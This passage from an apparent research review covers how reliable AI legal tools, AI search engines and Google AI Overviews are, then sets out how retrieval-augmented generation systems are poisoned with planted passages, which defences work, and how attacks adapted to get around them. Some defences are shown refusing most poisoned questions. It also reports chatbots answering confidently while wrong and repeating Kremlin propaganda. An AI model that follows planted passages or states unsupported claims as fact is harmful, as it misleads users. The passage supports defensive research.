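The comparison has two weaknesses, and both put the commercial tools at a disadvantage. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background that the other systems received. The answer key, which came from US Department of Labor attorneys, was also missing some state laws that the attorneys had overlooked. Correcting for this raised the accuracy of STARA, a research tool that some of the paper's authors helped build, from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make the same correction for Westlaw or Lexis+ AI, which may also have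 lost marks for correct answers.

Errors from these products still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, addressed a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. LLRX reports that the cited cases were real but that the brief contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that this kind of failure still occurs with a product newer than those tested in 2024.

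### AI search engines and news

News is easier to audit than law because the right source for a passage is usually beyond dispute. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

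More than 60% of the 1,600 hand-graded answers were incorrect, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The grading covered the article, publisher and link, so broken links contributed to some of the errors. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited a link that led to an error page.

The tools rarely indicated when they had failed. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok declined less often than the free ones, so they gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Joren and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models retrieved documents.

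The 60% figure is too pessimistic as a measure of everyday reliability. Few people paste in a paragraph to find its source, and keyword search excels at matching exact words. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool that complied with the block might have been unable to find the article, though it could still have reported this. The test is better evidence of how the tools behave when a search fails than of how often searches fail. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they warn that a repeat would probably produce different answers.

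The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a test closer to ordinary use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

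AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall rate would fall from 45% to about 35%, assuming each of the four assistants supplied a quarter of the answers.

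The 20% figure is more useful to readers who mainly want to know whether the news is accurate. A missing attribution matters to the broadcaster whose work goes uncredited, but it does not make the answer false. The broadcasters were also judging products that compete with them for readers, but their journalists are well placed to notice a garbled news story, and they found problems in every country and language tested. The EBU reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study but cautions that the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

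### Google's AI Overviews on hard factual questions

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a Gemini model writes from retrieved web pages. They appear above the ordinary search results, so users can see them without choosing an AI product. Two studies from 2026 checked Overviews against the pages they cite, and their figures look very different.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, did the first audit at the request of The New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Software took questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, and typed them into Google. When an AI Overview appeared, the software saved it along with the passages it cited. GPT-5 then compared the Overview with the known answer, and HallOumi++, a detector made by Oumi, judged whether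 the cited passages supported each sentence of the Overview.

The main results cover 1,609 Overviews written by Gemini 3 in early 2026.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct, and every claim supported | 39% |
| Correct, but at least one claim unsupported | 52% |
| Incorrect | 9% |

The cited passages supported 67% of 4,876 claims. An Overview counted as "correct" if it got the fact the question asked for right, even if other details were wrong. For example, if the question asked for the year of a treaty, an Overview that gave the right year but the wrong city would still count as correct.

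Google objected that people don't search for the kind of thing SimpleQA asks, and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers a smaller version that its own staff have checked. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions, which suggests that the wrong answers shift the 91% by only a few points. This comparison doesn't address whether the questions are representative, because the smaller version is drawn from the same set. Overviews are probably correct more often on everyday searches than on questions chosen to be hard.

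The figures for support have a different weakness, because HallOumi++ was given only the passages that Google's citations highlighted, along with the page titles and addresses. Webb concedes that Gemini may have used other text on the same pages, or unlisted sources. A claim could therefore count as unsupported even if it appeared on the cited page, two paragraphs below the highlighted passage.

### Google's AI Overviews on trending searches

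In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University collected trending searches in 19 categories every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and entered them into Google, 55,393 in all. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

An LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 individual factual claims, compared each claim with the full text of every page its Overview cited, and sorted the claims into five groups.

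| Verdict | Share of claims | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | A director won an Oscar for a screenplay, and a cited page confirms it |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., which the cited pages imply |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, but another cited page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page describes a loop around it |
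| Not addressed | 7.0% | A ticket seller has tickets for a festival, but no cited page mentions that seller |

The last three groups, which differ a good deal in seriousness, make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. A claim that no cited page addresses may well be true, and someone who checks it will at least notice that the support is missing. A claim that its cited page contradicts is worse, because the Overview presents that page as evidence and a reader who doesn't open it can't know about the contradiction.

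Citing more credible sources might not reduce unsupported claims. The sites that Overviews cited had higher credibility ratings than the ordinary first page of results for the same searches (0.73 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1), but an Overview's source ratings had almost no relation to whether its claims were supported (the correlation was about 0.05). This would be expected if most errors occur when the model writes the Overview rather than when it selects sources. However, the low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratings were designed for news sites and covered only 60% of the cited pages, and errors in measuring either credibility or support would hide a real relation.

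The share of supported claims was highest in health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%). Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter standards to these subjects. The health figure comes from only 74 Overviews.

### Reconciling the two studies

Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of Overviews were fully supported, and Webb found that 39% were both fully supported and correct. The similarity is largely a coincidence, because Webb's Overviews contained about three claims each and a third of all claims failed, while Xu and colleagues' contained about 13 each and a ninth failed.

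The formula for repeated attack attempts also applies to claims. If each of an answer's n claims is unsupported with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for Xu and colleagues' rate of 11%, a lower estimate of 5.3% (explained below), and Webb's rate of 33%.

| Claims in the answer | p = 5.3% | p = 11% | p = 33% |
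|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% | 86% |
| 8 | 35% | 61% | 96% |
| 12 | 48% | 75% | 99% |

If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 44% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, which is much less tolerable than the rate for single claims seems.

The formula assumes that claims fail independently, which Xu and colleagues' data show is too pessimistic. For an Overview with 12 claims, the median number, the formula gives a 75% chance of at least one unsupported claim, but only 58% of Overviews contained one. Some of the gap arises because Overviews vary in length. The rest suggests that unsupported claims cluster in certain Overviews. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. In Webb's results, at most 61% of Overviews contained an unsupported claim, which is also below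 the formula's prediction of 70%.

The real disagreement is therefore between 33% and 11% of claims. At least three differences in method push Webb's figure up. First, HallOumi++ judged whole sentences, while Xu and colleagues judged single facts. If a sentence contains three facts, and each lacks support 11% of the time, about 30% of such sentences will contain an unsupported fact. This difference alone could explain nearly the whole gap, although neither study reports how many facts a typical sentence contained.

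Second, Webb compared claims with short passages, while Xu and colleagues compared them with whole pages. Third, the queries differed. SimpleQA questions cover obscure facts that appear on few pages, while trending searches concern events that many sites are writing about at the time. Checking the same Overviews by both methods would show how much each difference matters. Until then, 11% is the better estimate for popular searches, and 33% is best read as an upper figure for obscure ones.

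Neither set of queries represents what people ask Google. More than half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, and only 278 of the 55,393 were about health. They also sent all their searches from one part of the United States, using a browser with no history. Webb used well under half of the SimpleQA questions, keeping only those for which Google showed an Overview and the software could find the passage that each citation led to.

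### Missing pages and automated judges

An automated audit can wrongly count a claim as unsupported when it fails to read the cited page. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of citations. About 60% of the claims they labelled contradicted or not addressed came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

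That lower figure understates Google's share of unsupported claims. A missing page could support a claim that the other pages don't address, but it can't remove a contradiction on a page the researchers read. If only those unaddressed claims are counted as supported, the unsupported share is about 6.7%.

Pages that change cause a similar problem. The cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, because most of those searches were for weather forecasts. Google had taken the temperatures from a live feed, and the forecast had changed by the time the researchers' software read the cited page hours or days later. If climate Overviews contained the usual number of claims, removing them all would lower the overall unsupported share only from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

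Grok's errors as the judge could instead have made the reported unsupported share too low. Two people rechecked 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each group, and agreed with 98. Both mistakes were too favourable to Google, one among the clearly supported claims and one among the vaguely supported ones. If 5% of all the claims that Grok passed lacked support, the true unsupported share would be about 15%. But two mistakes are too few to give a reliable rate. They may also have been less serious, since a claim that isn't clearly supported can still be vaguely supported. When Grok split a sample of Overviews into separate facts, it also missed about 17% of them, so those facts were never checked.

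Together, these corrections put the unsupported share for trending searches between 5% and 15%. The finding that cited pages contradict 2.7% of claims is less open to dispute, except where a page has changed.

Webb's judge is harder to assess. Oumi staff checked its verdicts by hand on 25 correct Overviews, or roughly 75 claims at about three per Overview, and found error rates of 0% in one direction and about 3% in the other. The tests of claim checkers showed that detectors of this kind often do much worse on difficult text. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so nobody else could repeat the measurement, whereas Xu and colleagues used a model that anyone can pay to use and published their instructions to it. Oumi also had a commercial interest in showing that its detector finds errors.

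### Products that change between audits

Audits take months, and the products change in the meantime. The Stanford team tested Westlaw and Lexis+ AI in spring 2024, but its results did not appear in a journal until 2025, after LexisNexis had replaced its tool. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 paper on legal AI, notes that evaluations appear slowly in a fast-changing field and that the existing ones measure different tasks. A lower error rate in a later study may therefore reflect an easier test.

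The best way to measure how a product has changed is to ask both versions the same questions. Webb did this with 158 questions when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3.

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2, late 2025 | Gemini 3, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 94% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The rise in correct answers amounts to about eight questions and could be chance. The fall in fully supported answers is probably real, but it doesn't show that Gemini 3 fabricates more. Gemini 3 may write longer answers, which would give each Overview more chances to include an unsupported claim, or it may draw more on parts of the page that Google's citations don't highlight. Webb gives no claim counts for the two versions, so readers can't tell these explanations apart.

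Newer models don't reliably cite better in law either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent decline in the rate of hallucinated citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. In that research, GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Buyers therefore can't assume that an update has fixed the errors found in an old audit, or that a product that did well then is still as good.

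## Laboratory experiments on poisoned document collections

In laboratory experiments on corpus poisoning, researchers add false passages to a copy of a document collection. Because they know which passages are false, they can count how often those passages change an answer. The audits, by contrast, covered pages that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had written to deceive an AI system.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

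*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, describes an attack that most later work builds on. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and plants passages in the document collection to make the system give that answer.

A planted passage must meet two conditions. The search has to return it (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the false answer after reading it (the generation condition). If the search returns planted passages for a share r of the target questions, and the model then gives the attacker's answer to a share g of those, the attack success rate is

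r · g.

The attack fails if either share is low. Texts that the search almost always returned but that asserted no false answer succeeded on at most 6% of questions. False passages not adapted to the search succeeded on 57% to 100% of questions, depending on the question set. A passage about a subject tends to resemble questions about that subject anyway.

For the main test, Zou and colleagues took 100 short factual questions from each of three public datasets. They planted five passages for each question, and the system retrieved five passages to use in its answer. The attacker could not read the collection, query the search model or query the LLM. The table gives the range of success rates across eight LLMs of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

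| Question set | Passages in the collection | Right answers without an attack | Attack success rate | Planted share of the retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 88–97% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 93–99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 89–96% | 89% |

The last column largely explains the success rates. Only five passages among millions were planted, but the model read only five, and nearly all of those were false. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 passages, so that planted ones made up about a tenth, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high for such a small share of the evidence.

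The attack also worked on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, succeeding 94% to 100% of the time. It succeeded less often (52% to 72%) against an agent that could search several times before answering. The system retrieved planted passages for only 0.3% of unrelated questions, and they changed none of the answers, so a developer who tracked average accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

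### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know the question in advance and be able to write to the collection, but the exact wording of the question seems to matter less. When Zou and colleagues had an LLM reword each question before the search, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

Write access is a bigger obstacle, though how big depends on the collection. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. Poisoning a company's internal files usually requires an insider or a way to get outside documents in. Anyone can publish on the open web, but commercial search engines also rank pages by factors such as site reputation, which the experiment did not simulate.

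*PoisonedRAG* also assumes that the attacker can plant several passages per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that most published attacks need enough planted texts to outnumber the correct ones, which is often unrealistic, and proposes an attack that needs only one. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the effect of the number of planted passages, using Zou and colleagues' passages and Llama-3-8B. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 HotpotQA responses with one planted passage and in 96 with five. It also appeared in 17 with no attack, since a response can mention a false answer without choosing it.

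So planting more passages helps the attacker, but a majority isn't necessary. In each of the 96 cases, at least one planted passage could produce the attacker's answer by itself. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, was about as vulnerable, with 57 and 95 responses.

### Larger collections and building regulations

The attack may become less successful as a collection grows. A 2026 student project by J. Lin reproduced it and found such a decline as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand, according to Yingyan He's 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. If size is all that matters, this finding is hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' results on 21 million passages.

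The content of the added documents probably matters more. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) enlarged collections with texts relevant to the target questions, and attack success consistently dropped. Without an attack, more of the top five results contained the right answer in the larger collections. Randomly chosen documents do not add right answers to the top results in this way. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which padded its collections with such documents, warns that its results do not show how the attack would perform on the full collection.

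*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a different attack on collections of 100,000 to 21 million passages. As the collection grew, the share of questions for which the search returned a planted passage fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and attack success fell by 18.3 percentage points. If the model had followed retrieved planted passages at the same rate, success could have fallen by at most 12.2 points, so it must have followed them less often, perhaps because it saw more genuine passages beside them. If so, a question that many pages answer should be harder to poison than an obscure one.

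The thesis by He tested poisoning on UK building regulations, where a false answer might understate the required width of an escape stair. The system, LightRAG, uses an LLM to extract a graph of entities and their relations from the documents, then answers from both the passages and the graph's descriptions. He registered the hypotheses before the first attack. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, or 22%. An attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22 of the 150, although He had predicted that the graph would be the easier target.

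The search returned planted text every time, even with one planted passage per question, so the attack usually failed at the generation condition. One possible reason is that LightRAG gave the model up to 20 passages, so five planted ones could be as little as a quarter of the total. Other possible reasons are that the model was newer than those in *PoisonedRAG* and that He counted an attack as successful only if the response gave the false value and omitted the right one. The study can't separate these causes, and it covers one system with one LLM. Sampling error alone would allow a true success rate of about 16% to 29%.

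Even so, 22% is high for regulations that protect lives, and users would have had little warning, because the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points under attack while accuracy fell by 21.6. In a separate test by He, the planted documents were invented notices of amendments to the rules. The system repeated them in all 18 of its answers, often alongside the correct value, so the scoring counted many of those answers as right.

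The choice of LLM also affects attack success on ordinary document collections. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), success rates ranged from 46.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Meta's Llama 4. A success rate for RAG therefore means little without details of the model, the number of passages retrieved and the documents that compete with the planted ones.

### Defences during the search

A defence can act during the search, on its results, or both. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two defences that need little compute because they change the search and not the LLM.

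RAGPart splits each document into fragments, turns each fragment into a vector, and averages the vectors in different combinations. It then searches with every combination and keeps the documents that come up most often. If one of a document's five fragments is planted and RAGPart averages three at a time, the planted fragment appears in six of the ten combinations but contributes only a third of each of those averages. RAGMask hides short stretches of a retrieved document one at a time. If hiding a stretch makes the document much less similar to the question, RAGMask discards that stretch and ranks the document again.

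Pathmanathan and colleagues report that both defences consistently reduced attack success across four kinds of attack and four search models. But they count an attack as successful if the search returns at least one malicious document, whatever the LLM then answers, so their rates are not comparable with those of Zou and colleagues. To assess whether the defences make the search worse, they measure how often it still finds at least one relevant document, but they don't count harmless documents wrongly removed.

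Their test also favours this kind of defence. The malicious documents were randomly chosen, irrelevant ones that the attacker altered so that the search would return them. Both defences work by finding a small part of a document that accounts for its high rank. A false document that is entirely about the right subject has no such part, and Zou and colleagues found that false passages often succeed without being adapted to the search.

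### Defences after the search

Passages planted to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another, and the defence in *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to find them. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then deletes the most suspicious group of three or more, judged by its size, how similar its members are and how well they match the question. In 862 of 900 cases, all the planted passages ended up in one group.

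The table shows results for Llama-2-13B using the passages Zou and colleagues released. The rates without a defence come from *PoisonedRAG*, so small differences in set-up may affect the comparison.

| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GuardRAG | Planted passages removed | Harmless passages removed | Right answers under attack, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 95% | 2% | 100% | 6% | 86% |
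| HotpotQA | 98% | 6% | 100% | 3% | 88% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 8% | 95% | 10% | 80% |

These are strong results against five coordinated passages. The weakest average, 16.2%, was on MS-MARCO, for attacks written with full knowledge of the search model. Jiao and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who want a particular false answer and plant passages that reinforce each other. One or two planted passages are too few to form a group that GuardRAG would delete, though Dahal and Xiong found that one was often enough for an attack to succeed. Genuine passages that agree closely can also look like a suspicious group. GuardRAG limits this risk by grouping only very similar passages.

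### A layered defence

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combine two layers. (An older defence with the same name is a different system.) They first train the search model to rank false rewrites of a document below the original. The second layer has the LLM answer once with all the retrieved passages and once with each passage left out. It scores passage i as

(1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, uᵢ),

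where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and uᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty drops when the passage is gone. The system removes the passage with the highest score before writing the final answer. With five passages, this takes six times as much computing as an ordinary answer.

When a tenth of the data was poisoned, attacks succeeded on 7.2% of questions with the trained search alone and on none with the second layer. The zero is limited evidence for the second layer because the attack was weak. Even against an ordinary keyword search with no defence, it succeeded on at most 1.1% of questions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their false passages, which an LLM wrote by altering real ones, may understate the strength of real attacks. On how the defence affects harmless documents, they report only that the search found the relevant document almost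 as often as in a clean collection, with a difference of at most 3 percentage points.

The second layer can miss false passages that agree with each other. If only one of the five passages names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, removing it may change the answer to Sam Altman, which gives that passage a high score. If two passages name Cook, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, and then neither gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues did not test the defence on the passages from *PoisonedRAG*, and they call that test the most important next step. They also exclude hidden instructions, manipulation of opinions, floods of irrelevant documents, backdoor triggers, malicious queries and attacks designed with access to the model's internals.

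A detector's success can depend on how many passages the attacker plants. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search scores, set to flag 1% of clean results. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of 60 responses containing the attacker's answer when there was one planted passage, and none of 96 when there were five. A single false passage stands out from four genuine ones, but when all five are false, they look alike. GuardRAG has the opposite weakness, so a defender might want both kinds of check.

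### Blocking the attacker's answer without giving the right one

Most studies judge a defence by how far it lowers attack success, which leaves out what the user gets when an attack fails. In the invented example below, 100 people ask questions that an attacker has targeted, and three defences each cut attack success from 75% to 5%.

| | Right answer | Attacker's answer | Other wrong answer | No answer |
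|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 80 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Attack, no defence | 15 | 75 | 6 | 4 |
| Attack, defence A | 18 | 5 | 7 | 70 |
| Attack, defence B | 25 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Attack, defence C | 72 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

Defence A mostly refuses to answer. Defence B removes genuine passages along with the planted ones and leaves the model to guess. Only defence C gives most people what they asked for. A better summary is the share of lost right answers that a defence restores,

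(right answers with defence − right answers without it) / (right answers before the attack − right answers without defence),

where the defended and undefended figures are both for the system under attack. This comes to 5% for defence A, 15% for B and 88% for C.

A refusal is usually better than a false answer, especially if the user can look up the regulation. But a system that refuses whenever it finds suspicious documents gives an attacker a way to shut it down for a chosen subject. Refusals also make a defence look better at detection than it is. If a system refuses a share ρ of questions at random, attack success falls from a to

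a · (1 − ρ),

so refusing three quarters of all questions cuts attack success by three quarters without identifying a single false passage.

In He's test, six of seven combinations of defences kept attack success within the target. But every combination that checked answers against the cited evidence did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and this check lowered accuracy on a clean collection by up to 74 points. The check never identified a contradiction and only failed to confirm answers, including correct ones. Restricting the search to a list of approved documents worked much better, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But that defence does not check whether a document is true, and text from unapproved documents could still reach the model through the graph.

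A defence can also cause the attacker's answer to appear where it would not have appeared otherwise. Dahal and Xiong recorded four responses to each question, with and without the attack and with and without the defence. If P is the number of questions on which a defence removes the attacker's answer and J is the number on which it introduces it, the net reduction is

P − J.

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, an adapted version of the TrustRAG defence, which filters passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them, removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses containing that answer stayed at 60 out of 100. Counting only the 20 removals would have suggested that the defence stopped a third of the successful attacks.

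That result is partly an artefact of the scoring, which counted any response containing the attacker's answer. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended system had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. An LLM judge classified 35 responses as endorsing the attacker's answer without the defence and 11 with it. Its verdict was uncertain for 10 of the defended responses, but even if all 10 were endorsements, the defence would have reduced the total.

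Other studies also count some responses as both correct and successful attacks. In one of GuardRAG's tests, 99% of GPT-5's responses contained the right answer and 13% contained the attacker's, so at least 12% counted as both. *Architecture Matters* (2026) avoids this by counting an attack as successful only if the response gives the attacker's answer and not the correct one.

The scoring rule can also change which defence looks best. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, TrustRAG did slightly worse than a keyword-voting defence adapted from the certified system of Xiang and colleagues when scored by counting mentions of the attacker's answer (46 against 42), but much better when scored by the judge (7 against 20). Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence made results worse, raising endorsements from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

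It is still unclear whether TrustRAG leaves users with correct answers. On 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions, the judge confirmed 29 responses as correct with TrustRAG and 87 without a defence. It left 147 responses undecided with TrustRAG and 80 without, and many of these may have been correct. These figures are rough, because the judge agreed with human readers on correctness in only 50 of 98 cases when its undecided verdicts counted as disagreements.

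### Attacks adapted to the defence

Testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence, is incomplete. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attack designed to beat RAGPart would need vectors of unusual length, which would be hard to produce and easy to detect. This argument is plausible but untested. The team trained a new attack as a stress test, but against the search model rather than their defences. Kumar and colleagues excluded several stronger kinds of attack from their study.

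Jiao and colleagues ran adaptive stress tests and recorded how often at least three planted passages still reached the top ten. This check is useful because an attacker who makes the passages less alike to escape the grouping may also make them less likely to come up in the search. A defence that forces this trade-off can be worthwhile even if attackers sometimes beat it.

In He's tests, the adaptive attacker gained nothing by adapting, but it wrote each passage only once and did not revise it in response to the defence's verdicts. In one test, the defended system answered only about 2% of questions even before the attacker adapted, so there was almost no room to see the attack improve. For these reasons, He does not treat the result as evidence of robustness.

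Defences were less effective when researchers designed attacks to get around them. *Semantic Chameleon* found that combining keyword search with vector search cut one attack's success rate from 38% to 0%, but an attack designed for both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that using a second model to reorder the search results greatly weakened earlier attacks but did not stop an attack adapted to it.

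### Where defences are scarce

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 works published up to April 2026, of which 64 mainly propose attacks and 56 mainly propose defences. Forty-two of the attacks tamper with the collection before any search, but only four of the defences work mainly at that point, by checking where documents come from or repairing the collection. Most defences instead try to recognise false passages later, which becomes harder as attackers write fluent passages that fit the rest of the collection.

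The survey separates attacks on questions known in advance from attacks with broader targets, such as any future question about a company. Thirty-one attack papers study broader targets, compared with two defence papers. Some of the 31 study how to extract private documents rather than change answers, so the gap is smaller for poisoning alone. The reviewers selected most of their 135 works from 552 eligible ones, so the counts partly reflect their choices.

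Defences at the point of entry are still surprisingly scarce, given how well a list of approved documents worked for building regulations. A company can control what enters its own collection if it checks documents against the list before indexing them and keeps the list up to date. A system that answers from the open web has no comparable list, because its usefulness depends on reading pages that nobody has approved.

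## Manipulated sources in real use

Governments and companies publish pages that seem designed to influence what chatbots tell people. Researchers can't control the web the way they control a laboratory collection, so most studies ask chatbots about false claims already circulating and count how often the answers repeat them. The rates range from 5% to about 70%, largely because the researchers asked the chatbots different questions.

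### The Pravda network

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it launched in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and now covers 49 countries in dozens of languages. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own, and it put out more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found at least 207 provably false claims on the network.

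*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes a March 2025 NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

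In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a reply published that October in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

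Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets have hardly covered. A search on such a topic returns whatever pages exist, however bad. The answers fit this explanation, as the table shows.

| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
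| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims found only on pro-Kremlin sites | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Data voids can't be the only cause, because ChatGPT and Gemini received the same questions as Copilot and Grok but never cited Pravda. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited it, and Grok gave the other six. How each product searches for and selects sources must also matter. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, all without citing Pravda, so the study does little to explain where most of the false answers came from.

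### Why the rates differ

The choice of questions alone can change a test's result. Suppose a chatbot repeats 2% of false claims that reliable outlets have debunked and 40% of those that only propagandists have written about. It will repeat about 6% of the claims in a test where nine tenths have been debunked, and about 32% in a test where only a fifth have. These results differ by about as much as those of the real tests, even though the chatbot is the same.

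But the choice of claims doesn't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's own audit. Even if all 21 false answers had been to those five questions, the chatbots would have repeated the claims in only 13% of their 160 answers to them.

The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the remaining difference. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions and told the chatbots to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list their sources. They write that NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and its audit had been public for almost seven weeks when Alyukov and colleagues ran their questions on 22 April. By then developers had had time to respond, and coverage of the audit may have filled some of the gaps in available information.

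Alyukov and colleagues also fairly criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its grading rules, since outsiders can't repeat the test without them. They are less convincing when they say NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false, because The Decoder's breakdown counts debunked claims separately. Some of the 33% may still have included warnings, however.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. This is close to a worst case, since the study deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and "contested" is a broader category than "false". A 2026 study by the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian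 group under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. Another 31% used the claims without mentioning where they came from, which a study that counted only endorsements would miss.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary users see propaganda, which also depends on how often people ask about such claims. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

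### Manipulation or missing coverage

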